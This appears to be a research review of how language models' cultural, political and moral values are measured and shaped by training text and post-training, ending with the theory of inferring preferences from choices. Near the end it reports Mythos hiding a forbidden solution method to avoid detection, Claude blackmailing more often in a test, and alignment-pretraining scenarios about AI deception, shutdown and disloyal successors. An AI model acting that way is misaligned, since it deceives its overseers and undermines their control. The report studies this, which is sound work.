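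Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one multilingual model's moral and civic judgements with the World and European Values Surveys. The judgements changed with the language of the question, but the changes did not reproduce the differences between countries. Agreement with the surveys was again highest for WEIRD countries. A daughter who asks an assistant for advice in Turkish may therefore get a different answer than she would in English, but still not the one most people in Turkey would give her.

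*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models portrayed different countries very similarly, near the middle of almost every scale, while the countries' survey figures varied much more. Ranking countries by how well a model matches them is therefore risky, because a model that gives middling answers for every country will seem well aligned with those whose real answers are middling.

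According to a blog post by the investor Tunguz, *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 newer models. Most expressed secular and individualist values, far from those of most national populations. The models also differed widely from one another, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were close together at the individualist extreme, although one developer is American and the other Chinese. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that the pattern in the older studies has not disappeared.

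### How far the answers depend on the question

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements that many researchers had given to models. It scores people on two scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. The quiz has no neutral option, and ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had told the model to choose one of the quiz's answers.

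Without an instruction to choose one of the listed answers, most of the ten models the researchers tested seldom did so, and three of the four GPT models never did. The researchers read 100 of the responses in which the model did not choose. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model could not hold an opinion, and 63 set out both sides. For these models, a left-wing score on the quiz reflects answers that the researcher had to force them to give.

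The wording of the prompt also affected the answers. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "state your opinion" instead of asking how it perceived a statement, its position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same quiz. Across ten paraphrases, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. Yet both models in this test, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart under every paraphrase.

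The team then asked the same two models to argue a position in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice version to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Most of these changes moved the models to the right on economic questions and towards the libertarian side on social ones. But since every change was from agreement to disagreement, some of the apparent shift in ideology may come from a general tendency to disagree in free text or to agree in multiple-choice answers.

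*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other large models on 180 of the GlobalOpinionQA questions, reversing the order of the answer options or asking the models to give an option's number instead of its text. Such changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

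They also instructed the models to answer as people from 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from each other, or 1.9 times with a software-optimised prompt. This is compatible with the finding of Durmus and colleagues that naming a country moves a model towards it, because a model can move towards Russian opinion and still be further from it than American opinion is. The ratio of 6.1 probably overstates the problem, because GlobalOpinionQA combines many people's answers into one set of figures per country, and national averages differ less than single answers do. An individual Russian's answers might also be far from Russia's figures by this measure.

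Khan and colleagues also revisited a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original experiment made the model choose between saving people in one country and people in another. When Khan and colleagues offered "no preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, and all 11 countries came out equal. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries returned.

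This shows that GPT-4o will declare lives equal when it can, but not what it would do when a task forces a choice. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) forced five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4, to choose between pairs of options, either while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script, or with no task at all. They collected more than 1.2 million choices.

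In one experiment the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. The researchers compared every pair of writing tasks on every question and found a statistically significant difference in 37% of cases. They also tested Llama 3.3 70B with paraphrased prompts and different amounts of randomness in its output. For that model, the task mattered in 37% of comparisons, paraphrasing in 10% and randomness in 5%, which is about what chance alone would produce. Compared with their average rankings, all five models placed poorer countries higher in the video script and richer countries higher when given no task. Asking the question without a task, as most earlier studies did, therefore also slants the answers.

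The second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money, animals saved and changes to an AI system. The broad order of the outcomes barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but for a typical pair, the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for the other was 2.5 times as high in one task as in another. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system's modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions in the news article, the Reddit post or the bare question.

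A model writing a school essay may be predicting what such an essay would argue rather than expressing a value of its own. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. The distinction may matter little to somebody who publishes the essay or acts on the advice. It matters more for safety, because a developer wants to know whether a preference will persist in untested settings.

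Röttger and colleagues suggest a way to understand the instability. A base model can write as almost anybody, and post-training pushes it towards a single character. The models they tested seemed to be between the two. They gave the same answer on some statements however the researchers asked, but seemed to draw from a range of opinions on others. People's survey answers also depend on wording, but far less than the models' answers do.

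Some questionnaire results can still be useful despite these problems. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and shuffled answers, and their conclusions held. An average over 1,498 questions can be stable even when individual answers vary. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their designs in advance, so that nobody can pick the format that gives the most quotable result, but they do not call survey methods invalid.

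### What a developer's logs add

Companies that run AI assistants can also study the values expressed in real conversations, which rarely resemble surveys. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025 on Anthropic's Claude service. A classifier kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgement than on fact. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in the assistant's replies in each conversation, counting as a value any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to guide them. To protect privacy, no human at the company read the users' conversations.

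The list contained 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), and transparency (17.4%). Three-quarters of the values, including "filial piety", each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of conversations. "Healthy boundaries" appeared unusually often in relationship advice.

The study also classified how Claude responded to users' values. Claude supported them in 42.7% of the conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. Strong resistance occurred mostly when users wanted harmful or explicit content. In about a fifth of the supportive conversations where the user had stated a value, Claude expressed the same one. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is appropriate responsiveness or flattery.

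Because this material comes from real use, it can't be criticized as artificial. It shows which considerations come up, how often, and alongside which others. Rare values such as "dominance" also helped the researchers find possible jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), which they passed to safety teams to investigate. But the labels are too general to show whose side a reply took. An assistant that tells a woman to set "healthy boundaries" with her father might mean that she should phone him on Sundays or that she should stop paying his rent. The study also didn't compare the replies with the opinions of any population, so it can't show whether Claude's advice is more American than its users' own views.

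The classifiers add their own uncertainty. Human reviewers judged the extracted values accurate in 98.8% of the cases they checked, but the classifier found user values in 45% of conversations with one prompt and user values to respond to in 64% with another. The first prompt counted only values that the user had stated outright, which may explain the difference. Claude also classified the values in its own responses, and a model trained to be helpful may be quick to see helpfulness. The privacy rules removed any feature that occurred in only a few conversations, so the unusual concerns of a small community would be among the first removed.

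Anthropic has published the list of values and their frequencies, but outsiders cannot rerun the analysis on the original conversations. An independent team could apply the method to public logs such as WildChat, although people who agree to share their chats may differ from those who don't. A developer's study of its own product is more trustworthy when outsiders can choose the sample and the questions.

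### Which findings survive a change of method

The best-supported finding is that models' answers are closer to those of rich Western populations than to those of others. Studies of models from 2020 to 2026 have found this using two distance measures, cognitive tests and the World Values Survey. It is much less certain whether long pieces of personal advice show the same pattern, because most of these studies rely on questions with fixed answers. The exception, the study of GPT-3's summaries, is small and impressionistic, and the Claude logs provide no evidence on this.

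It also does not follow that models favour Western countries. In experiments by Trhlik and colleagues, models from Mistral, Alibaba and Anthropic tended to favour poorer countries on subjective questions, such as which has the more interesting culture. An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini found the opposite preference and treated it as built into such systems.

The evidence for the direction of models' political lean is stronger than the evidence for its size. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by the researcher David Rozado showing that models lean the same way on different political tests, and the two models that Röttger and colleagues tested with paraphrased prompts stayed in the libertarian left. Ceron and colleagues averaged 2,160 answers to each policy statement, which also reduces the effect of wording. But GPT-3.5 and Mistral moved to the right on economics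 in the essays, so none of these methods is precise enough to place a model at a single point on a political chart. The evidence by party is also older than the evidence by country, because OpinionQA compared Democrats and Republicans with models that OpenAI and AI21 Labs released before 2023.

Models can also change their answers when told whom to speak for, both in questionnaires and, as Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas showed, when giving advice. The changed answers are often stereotypes. For example, if a woman mentions that her family is from India, an assistant may give her father's wishes more weight than she or most of her relatives would.

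## What happens to a model's values when the training text is changed

Researchers test whether training text causes the political positions that correlate with it by training copies of the same model on different text and comparing them. Training a large model from scratch costs more than most universities can afford, so researchers usually train an existing model on additional text or train a small one from scratch.

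### Partisan news and Reddit posts

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran a well-known early test in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They collected six similarly sized sets of text, three of news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and three of posts from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning Reddit forums. They removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful so that they could measure the effect of non-hateful partisan writing. Then they continued pretraining two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each set.

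The researchers used the Political Compass Test to measure the models' political leanings. RoBERTa fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, so they followed each statement with "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". The test has two scales, each running from −10 to 10, and higher scores on the social scale are more conservative.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa's social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03, but most of the other shifts were small. Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score more than news articles did, by an average of 1.60 compared with 0.64, perhaps because people on forums argue more about social controversies. Text from after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 moved most of the retrained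 copies further from the centre than older text did. Training for longer and on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

The copies of each model differed only in the added text, so the text caused the differences between them. The meaning of the scores is less clear, because Röttger and colleagues later found that answers to this quiz depend heavily on its wording.

In the second half of the experiment, Feng and colleagues trained the original RoBERTa and four of its partisan copies to detect hate speech and false political claims, using the same labelled examples for each. Overall accuracy on hate speech barely changed, but accuracy on false claims fell from 88.8% for the original model to 86.0% for the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts.

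The copies also made different mistakes. The copy trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9% on hate speech against Black people and 86.2% on hate speech against white people, while the right-leaning Reddit copy scored 88.0% and 86.9%. Left-leaning copies were stricter with false claims from right-leaning media and more lenient with those from CNN and the *New York Times*, and right-leaning copies did the reverse. The pattern has exceptions. The paper describes right-leaning models as better at detecting hatred of men, but the right-leaning Reddit copy detected it worst of the four.

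These differences are a point or two, but platforms use classifiers of this kind to moderate posts. A political lean in one model's training text could affect which posts stay online for the next crawler to collect. Feng and colleagues also found that combining the partisan copies raised accuracy on false claims to 90.9%, compared with 88.6% for the best single copy.

### State media in the training text

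A government can publish far more than any blogger or carers' forum. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents six studies of whether state control of the press affects what models write. Most of the paper is about China, where researchers can trace some newspaper articles back to scripts from the central government.

The first study looked for such material in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. The team compared five-word sequences in the corpus with those in 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They found heavy overlap in 3.1 million pages, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among pages that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword.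 Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official websites would still collect most of this text from other sites that had copied it.

The 3.1 million pages are about 41 times as many as those from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. That ratio compares copied text with pages from a single website. When the researchers also searched for text copied from Wikipedia, the ratio fell to 12, which is a fairer figure and still large.

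Companies don't publish the training text of their commercial models, so the second study tested what those models had memorised. The researchers chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state material, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each, and counted near-exact completions. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Their training data very probably included the state's text, though this doesn't establish that the text changed the views they express.

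Only the third study altered the training text. The researchers took Llama 2, an open Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and continued pretraining separate copies on up to 64,000 documents of a single kind. The documents were scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. The researchers then gave every copy the same fine-tuning in English and used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a copy that had received only the fine-tuning.

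After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80% of the comparisons. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Some of the shift therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any sort, and the gap between scripted and unscripted news is the best measure of what the scripts add. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is a democracy, while the copy trained on ordinary web pages answered that it is an autocracy.

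The effect was strongest in Chinese. It was also clear in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, both of which share some written characters with Chinese. There was some effect in English.

This is good evidence that state-scripted news can change a model's answers, but we can't tell from it how much such news has changed ChatGPT's. The added articles were the last text the model was trained on before fine-tuning, and models retain text from late in training better than text from earlier. A commercial developer mixes articles like these into a far larger corpus.

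The fourth study therefore looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models. If Chinese text contains more of the state's views, a question asked in Chinese should get a more favourable answer than the same question in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions in both languages and translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell which language each had come from. Nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

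When a language model judged the answers, the figure for China was 69% for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company had the larger gap. Several of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, but none clearly did so about Britain or the United States.

The fifth study found the same pattern with 952 questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from WildChat and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The researchers also sampled requests about Chinese politics that people had made to ChatGPT in WildChat, and half were for pieces of writing such as school essays and work documents. A slanted answer can therefore appear under a student's or an official's name and reach people who never used the chatbot.

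In both studies the researchers controlled the language of the question, so they can say that the language changed the answer. The reason is less certain. Chinese writers who have never read a party newspaper may still write more favorably about China than English speakers do, and a model would learn that too. The questions on other subjects rule out only the possibility that answers in Chinese are more positive about everything.

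The sixth study is correlational. It covers 37 countries, including Poland, Japan and Turkmenistan, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in both the national language and English. The less free a country's press was, as rated by Reporters Without Borders, the more the answers in the national language tended to favour the government compared with those in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

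The pattern held when the team used Spanish or Chinese for comparison instead of English, and it did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. These checks make it unlikely that the pattern arose only because some languages produce more positive answers. They do not rule out other differences between countries with free and unfree media, such as how safe people feel criticising the government online. Self-censorship would also be state influence, but of a different kind from scripted news.

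Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence best explains the results of all six. There is a strong case that state text is in the training data and can shift a model, but the size of the effect on the models people use is still unknown.

Most of the audits are also old. The researchers collected the answers for the fourth and fifth studies between November 2023 and September 2024, and those for the sixth in early 2025. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer models for a companion website. Every newer model still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed the state's phrases far more often than the older ones. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers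 was −0.89. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China in both languages. Comparing languages can miss much of the slant in such a model because its English answers are favourable too.

Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been mostly unintended, but they expect governments to notice the opportunity. They suggest that an institution will have the most influence if it publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in the corpus and spoken mainly in one country. State outlets also have an advantage because they are often free to read, while independent newspapers charge readers or sue AI companies. When developers respect those newspapers' wishes and leave out their articles, they may increase the state's share of the training text.

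### What 80 written answers did to GPT-3

Developers can also change a model's values deliberately, possibly with very little text. Two OpenAI researchers, Solaiman and Dennison, showed this in 2021 in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They first wrote down positions on eight groups of sensitive topics. On relationships, for example, the model was to support standards that the people involved had agreed on. They then wrote 80 questions, 70 on broad subjects such as history and technology and ten on subjects that GPT-3 had handled badly. They hired a professional writer to answer the questions in line with the positions.

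The researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on the 80 answers. Raters who did not know which model had produced a text then scored it from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written positions. On relationships, the average rating rose from 3.04 to 4.23, but on terrorism it rose only from 3.26 to 3.47. The largest models improved most. Copies fine-tuned on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia improved less, so the gain did not come just from training on well-written prose.

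Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart among the 80 used for training. Solaiman and Dennison suggest that the model was drawing on similar writing in its pretraining text. They conclude that because this text is so broad, "nearly any position could theoretically be supported" by the same method. They list training a model on the opposite values as a possible experiment, but did not run it. If they are right, 80 answers affirming an adult child's duty to care for a parent would work about as well as 80 denying it.

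The ratings measured whether answers agreed with OpenAI's positions, not whether the advice was good. Asked "When should I propose?", the original GPT-3 mostly gave advice about saving for a ring. The fine-tuned version advised proposing if the time felt right and waiting if there was pressure. Solaiman and Dennison preferred the second answer but noted that treating marriage as a matter of love could impose a Western belief on people who see it differently. Raters following the instructions had no reason to lower the answer's score for that.

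### Filtering, rewriting and adding text

PALMS left GPT-3's pretraining unchanged. Some researchers now want to change the pretraining corpus, either by removing bad examples or by adding better ones.

One approach keeps harmful material but has a language model rewrite it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) includes instructions for turning such a text into a conversation between a parent and a middle-school-age child. The parent must keep the original ideas, rephrase the harmful parts, immediately explain why they are sensitive, and end with reassurance. This could avoid the losses caused by C4's word list. It also rewrites the words of many different writers as the speech of one type of parent, and somebody has to decide which ideas need the explanation.

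In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on so much text about AI systems that lie and seize power makes it behave worse. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they removed pages that discuss AI or describe sinister thinking machines, about 9% of the pretraining text. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and mixed in about 1% artificial documents, such as news stories and film plots, in which AI systems face a temptation and either give in or resist.

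The team then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad course of action. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The artificial documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether the effect would carry over to them.

| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
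|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would choose badly half the time, so 45% is weak evidence that ordinary web text teaches a preference for bad behaviour. The fall to 31% after filtering is better evidence that what people write about AI has some harmful effect. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues note that the added documents often show an AI system considering the wrong action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had seen few such decisions of any kind.

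The benefit lasted through post-training. After the same fine-tuning and preference training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This post-training focused on other dangers, such as toxic language and harmful requests, so a better-targeted version might have narrowed the gap. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the ordinary model afterwards, possibly because post-training can more easily suppress behaviour that a model has learned to recognise.

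Training on the good examples lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points on average. Each version had only one training run, the models are far smaller than commercial ones, and picking one of two answers is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The scenarios cover what an AI system should do about deception, shutdown and power, but not personal decisions such as whether a woman should leave her job to nurse her father.

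Developers can also filter post-training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has one model predict what bad behaviour a dataset will cause, then uses the prediction to decide which examples to drop. In one test on GPT-4.1, fine-tuning raised a misalignment score by 0.13 with the unfiltered data and by 0.09 with the filtered data, but the margin of error is too wide to be confident that the filter helped. Fine-tuning on a random half of the data raised the score by 0.21, which suggests that using less data does not help by itself.

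Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) go much further in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, proposing that developers rewrite the whole corpus as the experience of a single "I". Instead of the bare text of *Moby-Dick*, the model would read that "I" am reading *Moby-Dick* today. It would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about stewardship, and it would meet simple ideas of honesty before hard dilemmas. Aydin and colleagues report no experiments, but they expect a model raised this way to be much harder to turn against its values, because it would have learned its skills and values together.

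The results from Tice and colleagues give the proposal some support, since text seen in pretraining affected later behaviour. They also weaken the case for including good examples from the first token. Adding them only in the last 1% of the base model's training worked nearly as well: after post-training, the model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples ran throughout.

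The proposal would also give up the ordinary base model's ability to write as many different people. Aydin and colleagues regard this ability as a defect, but it lets an assistant give different advice to a family in Mumbai and one in Utrecht. The researchers suggest having existing models rewrite the training text, which would pass those models' values on to the next generation, much as GPT-3.5's neutrality seems to have passed to other models through WildChat. If a model can't function without the values it learned in training, its developer will find it hard to correct any that turn out to be wrong.

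### Whether values come with the text

If 80 answers can improve a model's advice on questions they don't mention, the model had probably already learned a good deal about values. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) builds an optimistic argument on this idea, in contrast to older writing on AI risk, which often imagined a machine that pursues a fixed goal and is indifferent to everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. The essay accepts the thesis as a matter of logic but argues that it is a poor guide to language models, because they learn by predicting what people write.

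To predict how a quarrel over a broken promise continues, a model has to represent that promises bind people and that making an excuse admits a fault. The essay adds that the meaning of words depends on how people use them, so a model can't learn a language without also learning many of its speakers' norms. Post-training then only has to select behaviour the model has already learned and make it more likely.

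Some of the evidence fits this account. Bhatia and colleagues found that models changed their positions early in fine-tuning, which would be surprising if they were learning those positions from scratch. The essay cites a March 2026 study in which base models predicted people's choices in repeated strategic games better than post-trained models did, by a ratio of nearly ten to one. People retaliate and return favours in repeated games, and the base models had apparently learned this pattern. The post-trained models were better at predicting choices in one-off games. The essay also cites a 2024 study in which models drifted back towards their pretraining behaviour when further training contradicted their post-training.

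But the results from Tice and colleagues count against the words "by default". Pretraining mattered in their experiment, but the model trained on ordinary web text still chose badly in 34% of the scenarios after post-training. The model that did best was trained on millions of documents that the researchers generated for the purpose.

The essay raises the hardest objection to its own argument, which is that a model that can predict moral behaviour need not behave morally, just as an actor who can play both a saint and a villain need not be a saint. It answers that post-training can draw on the model's wide range of possible behaviour. This is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than the one in the title, because it means that developers can get the model to behave well but still have to train it to do so.

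According to the essay, one result that would prove it wrong is if base models behaved the same however their prompts were framed. This test is too easy to pass, because a pure imitator with no values of its own would also change its behaviour with the prompt.

Mythos, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026, shows that a model can know a rule and still break it. According to the essay, Anthropic recorded rare cases in which Mythos reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. If it was trying to avoid detection, it had some grasp of the rule, since it would otherwise have had no reason to hide the first method.

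The essay interprets such cases as human failings that models learn from human text, along with human virtues. It cites research in which Anthropic strengthened a pattern associated with desperation inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then used blackmail more often in a test. On this view, the remedies are the ones that work on overstretched employees, such as clearer instructions, better checking and rewards for admitting failure. Those may well help, but they are controls that a developer adds afterwards, and a model that learned more from human writing would also learn more about how people get around controls.

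The argument also assumes that human text is a fair sample of human values, although the essay acknowledges that what a model inherits depends on its corpus. Some of what models inherited from Chinese text came from government scripts. Even a perfectly balanced corpus would not settle questions such as whether a daughter in Chengdu should give up her job.

In practice, the people who write the example answers or artificial documents choose the values. Tice and colleagues leave that choice outside the scope of their work. Solaiman and Dennison wrote that no single entity should have the power to determine how models everywhere behave, and that communities affected by a model's positions should help form them. For their own experiment, Solaiman and Dennison chose the positions themselves, guided mainly by American law and international human rights.

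## What theory proves about learning desires from choices

If a system could work out what people want from what they choose, developers would not have to write values down. Platforms hold huge records of choices, and RLHF relies on the choices of raters. Economists and computer scientists have proved several theorems about how much such records can reveal. The theorems hold however much data a company collects, but each rests on assumptions that may not be true of real people.

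### One person's choices

A shopper who takes tea when coffee costs the same presumably prefers tea. Economists call this a revealed preference, and Paul Samuelson built a theory of consumer behaviour on the idea in the 1940s. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell applied a similar idea to AI, now called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome, to find behaviour with a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Early versions picked the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

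People make mistakes, so later versions assume that people usually, but not always, choose what they value more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) identifies "Boltzmann rationality" as the most common model of this kind in AI. It gives the probability of choosing one of two options as 1/(1 + exp(−*bu*)), where *u* is how much more the person values that option than the other, and *b* is how closely their choices follow their values. A person with a *b* of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high *b* almost always picks what they value more.

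Suppose that a woman who looks after her father opens a video feed on 9 nights in 10, after he has gone to bed. The formula gives 90% when *bu* is about 2.2, and her record fixes nothing else. Very different accounts of her fit it equally well:

| Account of her behaviour | *b* | *u* | Pull of temptation | Chance of opening the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the feed and mostly does what she likes | 1 | 2.2 | 0 | 90% |
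| She likes it twice as much but chooses more erratically | 0.5 | 4.4 | 0 | 90% |
| She dislikes it and reliably does what she dislikes | −1 | −2.2 | 0 | 90% |
| She would rather stop, but temptation outweighs the wish | 1 | −1 | 3.2 | 90% |

In the last row, temptation adds 3.2 to a value of −1, which again makes 2.2. A recommender built to assume she likes the feed would look for more videos to show her, while one built to assume she would rather stop might help her close the app. Ten more years of the same record would not show which assumption is right, because all four accounts predict the same thing for every night.

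Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this. They divided a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation can't rule out any reward function, because there is always a possible planner that doesn't depend on the reward function and produces the same behaviour.

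Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same facts by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and showed that this makes matters little better. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very short:

- The woman wants nothing at all and simply behaves as she does.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing.
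- At every moment she wants to avoid what she is doing, and always fails.

A programmer who had a program for her behaviour could turn it into any of these absurd explanations with a few more lines. Every correct explanation must also produce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than that program. The absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. In the reversed version, she wants the opposite of what the original claims and plans to get the opposite of what she wants.

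A sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how tired she is, how strongly tiredness affects her, and why it affects her use of the feed more than her care for her father. Armstrong and Mindermann use psychology to argue for this claim but call it a conjecture. Their results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations take little code.

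A system that guessed wrong about what people want could do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues for an agent that knows nothing about which reward function is right. Whatever the agent does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

### Users who regret what they choose

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, studied people whose impulses conflict with their considered wishes. This describes most people who scroll late at night more realistically than assuming they are perfectly rational or perfectly perverse. The paper compares a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, not to make a profit, but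 it can observe only how long they stay.

The model user looks at posts one after another. While she is still interested, each post is worth *v* to her on average, compared with *W* for whatever else she could be doing. After each post, there is a probability *q* that she still wants to see more. There is also a probability *p* that the post appeals to her impulses and pulls her on to the next one, whether or not she wants to go on. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness". The average number of posts she sees is

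1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and her average net benefit is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In both formulas, the first part covers the posts she wanted to see and the second covers those she saw after she would have preferred to leave. Take *v* = 2 and *W* = 1:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Posts per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Fairly moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
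| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

So an average visit of ten posts can bring her a net benefit of either 10 or zero. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, her visits grow longer until the net benefit reaches zero. If the content became any more moreish, visiting would be a net loss, so she quits the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why heavy users sometimes suddenly delete their accounts.

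They prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising users' benefit if no content is very moreish and all content is of roughly equal value. Maximising engagement can fail even for users who never act on impulse, because a long series of instructional videos may keep people watching when a short one would have served them better. A platform therefore has to know what kind of content it has before it can interpret its engagement records, and field experiments on platforms have tried to find this out.

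This simple model assumes that the user's reflective side is right about what she wants, that she can predict how much she will scroll, and that posts do not depend on what she saw before. The first assumption matters most, because it supplies an answer that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

### Ways to narrow the answer

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly work out what others want and often agree about it, so they must share some assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and think that a system with a few good ones could learn the rest from data. If we assume only that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, we can reject the account in which the woman reliably does what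 she dislikes.

Under that assumption, we cannot tell whether she is enjoying herself or giving in to temptation, but observing her choices in a different setting might help. Suppose she can lock the app each morning for the coming night, and she feels no temptation in the morning. By the same formula, she would lock it on 10% of mornings if she likes the feed and on 73% if she would rather stop. This comparison works only if her morning choices are the better guide to what she wants. They may not be if, for example, she feels guilty in the morning about the only hour of the day she has to herself.

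Research on inverse reinforcement learning partly supports observing people in different environments to learn what they want. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, if a person always chooses optimally, observing them in enough different environments can identify their reward function except for its scale. This may not work for people who make mistakes, because the observer can attribute any new behaviour to a new mistake.

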